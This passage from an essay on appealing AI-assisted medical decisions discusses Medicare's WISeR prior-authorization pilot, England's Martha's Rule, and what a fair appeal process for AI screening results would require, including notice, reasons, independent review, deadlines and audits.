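Prior authorization is much rarer in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing wider use of it in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers some services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some orthopedic treatments for pain. It excludes emergency care.

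Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. Under CMS's rules for the pilot, only a licensed clinician may turn down a request. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary care. Although CMS adjusts their payments for the quality of their work, a company still gains from a denial that nobody challenges. The companies also choose and pay the clinicians who decide whether to approve the software's denials.

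A provider whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times and discuss it with a clinician. A formal appeal is possible only after the provider has delivered the care, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. For a nerve stimulator, the provider must first implant an expensive device without knowing who will pay for it. Most patients will presumably not get that far, so the appeal statistics will leave out those whose doctors gave up after the first refusal.

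Appeals in traditional Medicare have also been less successful. KFF reports that in 2022, before the pilot, people appealed 6.4 percent of denied prior authorization requests and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. A similar success rate in WISeR would not show that its AI was more accurate than nH Predict, because the services and the people who decide the appeals are different.

### Martha's Rule

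Patients in English hospitals can start a clinical review without a formal appeal. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, at age 13, after her parents raised concerns but could not get her moved to intensive care. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if she had been transferred earlier. Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also call at any hour for an urgent review by a different team.

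The National Health Service began the program in 143 hospitals in 2024 and has since extended it to all acute hospitals in England. According to NHS England, people made 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and 241 of them led to potentially life-saving changes in treatment. The hospitals themselves judged which changes were potentially life-saving, and without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of these patients would have received the same treatment a little later without a call.

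Only about 5 percent of calls had such a result, compared with the 80 percent of insurance appeals that succeed. The lower rate doesn't make Martha's Rule less useful. The calls are worthwhile, even without their other benefits, if one change that may save a life justifies 19 reviews that don't lead to one. A health service that discouraged calls to raise the success rate would lose some of the 241.

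Martha's Rule suits patients who can feel that something is wrong, or whose relatives can see it. When software misses a woman's breast cancer, she usually feels well, and staff do not ask her every day whether she agrees with the result. She would need a review she can request without symptoms.

### What an appeal against a screening result would need

A patient first has to know that there is a decision to appeal. Her results letter should state that software cleared her images, whether a radiologist looked at them, and how to ask for a review. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay learns of the refusal, but a normal result doesn't alert a patient that there is anything to appeal. The offer of a review therefore has to be in the letter itself, not on a website that she would visit only if she were already worried.

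She also needs reasons she can use. Since January 2026, American insurers have had to give a specific reason for each denial, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*. Ankolekar proposes that an explanation of medical AI should cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its known weaknesses for people like the patient, and the alternatives. A woman with a score of 3 could be told in a few lines that the threshold was 5, that about 3 in 100 women with her score have cancer, and that the software misses more cancers in dense breasts. She doesn't need a map of the pixels that influenced the score, and such a map may not reflect how the program produced the score.

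Patients should also get their score. The Lokken plaintiffs allege that naviHealth staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Showing patients their results and the data that produced them doesn't require revealing a program's code, and it gives someone a chance to notice a wrong birth date or another patient's blood test.

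The reviewer must be independent of the first decision. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an outside body. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. A screening program could send disputed images to a radiologist at another hospital, who would read them before seeing the AI's score. The radiologist would need the power to order a follow-up test as well as cancel one.

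In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had 72 hours to decide urgent requests for prior authorization and 14 days for others, a limit that has since dropped to seven days. An organization normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR, which is reasonable for a ten-year dementia forecast but too slow for a suspected melanoma. Missing a deadline has to have consequences, or a hospital could make every result final by not hiring enough reviewers. The patient's request could be granted automatically if the hospital doesn't answer in time, so Hanna's referral would lapse and the woman with a score of 3 would get her extra images.

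Some actions should wait until the appeal is over. Medicare already applies this rule to hospital discharges. A patient who appeals in time can stay until the day after the decision, paying only the usual charges for the extra days. A nursing facility patient has less protection because, if she loses her appeal, she may owe the cost of the days she waited. The Lokken plaintiffs describe the resulting choice between leaving care too early and paying for it out of pocket.

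In a screening program, the pause should cover steps that are hard to undo, such as selling a house, removing an organ or sending a prediction to an insurer. The patient should decide whether to pause, because waiting can also do harm. Els might lose the apartment she wants if the program froze her case, and a woman with a suspicious mammogram may want her biopsy immediately, while someone checks the score.

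A successful appeal also has to remain in effect. The plaintiffs allege that as soon as patients won, UnitedHealth asked for new records and started the denial process again. The company denies this claim too. If Piet wins and the software analyzes his records again the following month, it will probably produce the same score and flag. The program should record the reviewer's decision where the software or its users will take it into account, and reopen the case only if something has changed.

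Doctors could handle such appeals if few people filed them. Suppose an Alzheimer's program screens 100,000 people a year, and 18 percent of those flagged and 2 percent of those cleared appeal. That would be about 6,200 appeals a year. At half an hour each, they would occupy about two doctors, fewer than the program would need if doctors spent ten minutes reviewing every flag.

But 98 percent of the people cleared would not appeal. If those who will develop the disease appeal no more often than the others, about 1,960 of these 2,000 people would not appeal either. The program would therefore still need to audit a random sample of the cases nobody questioned.
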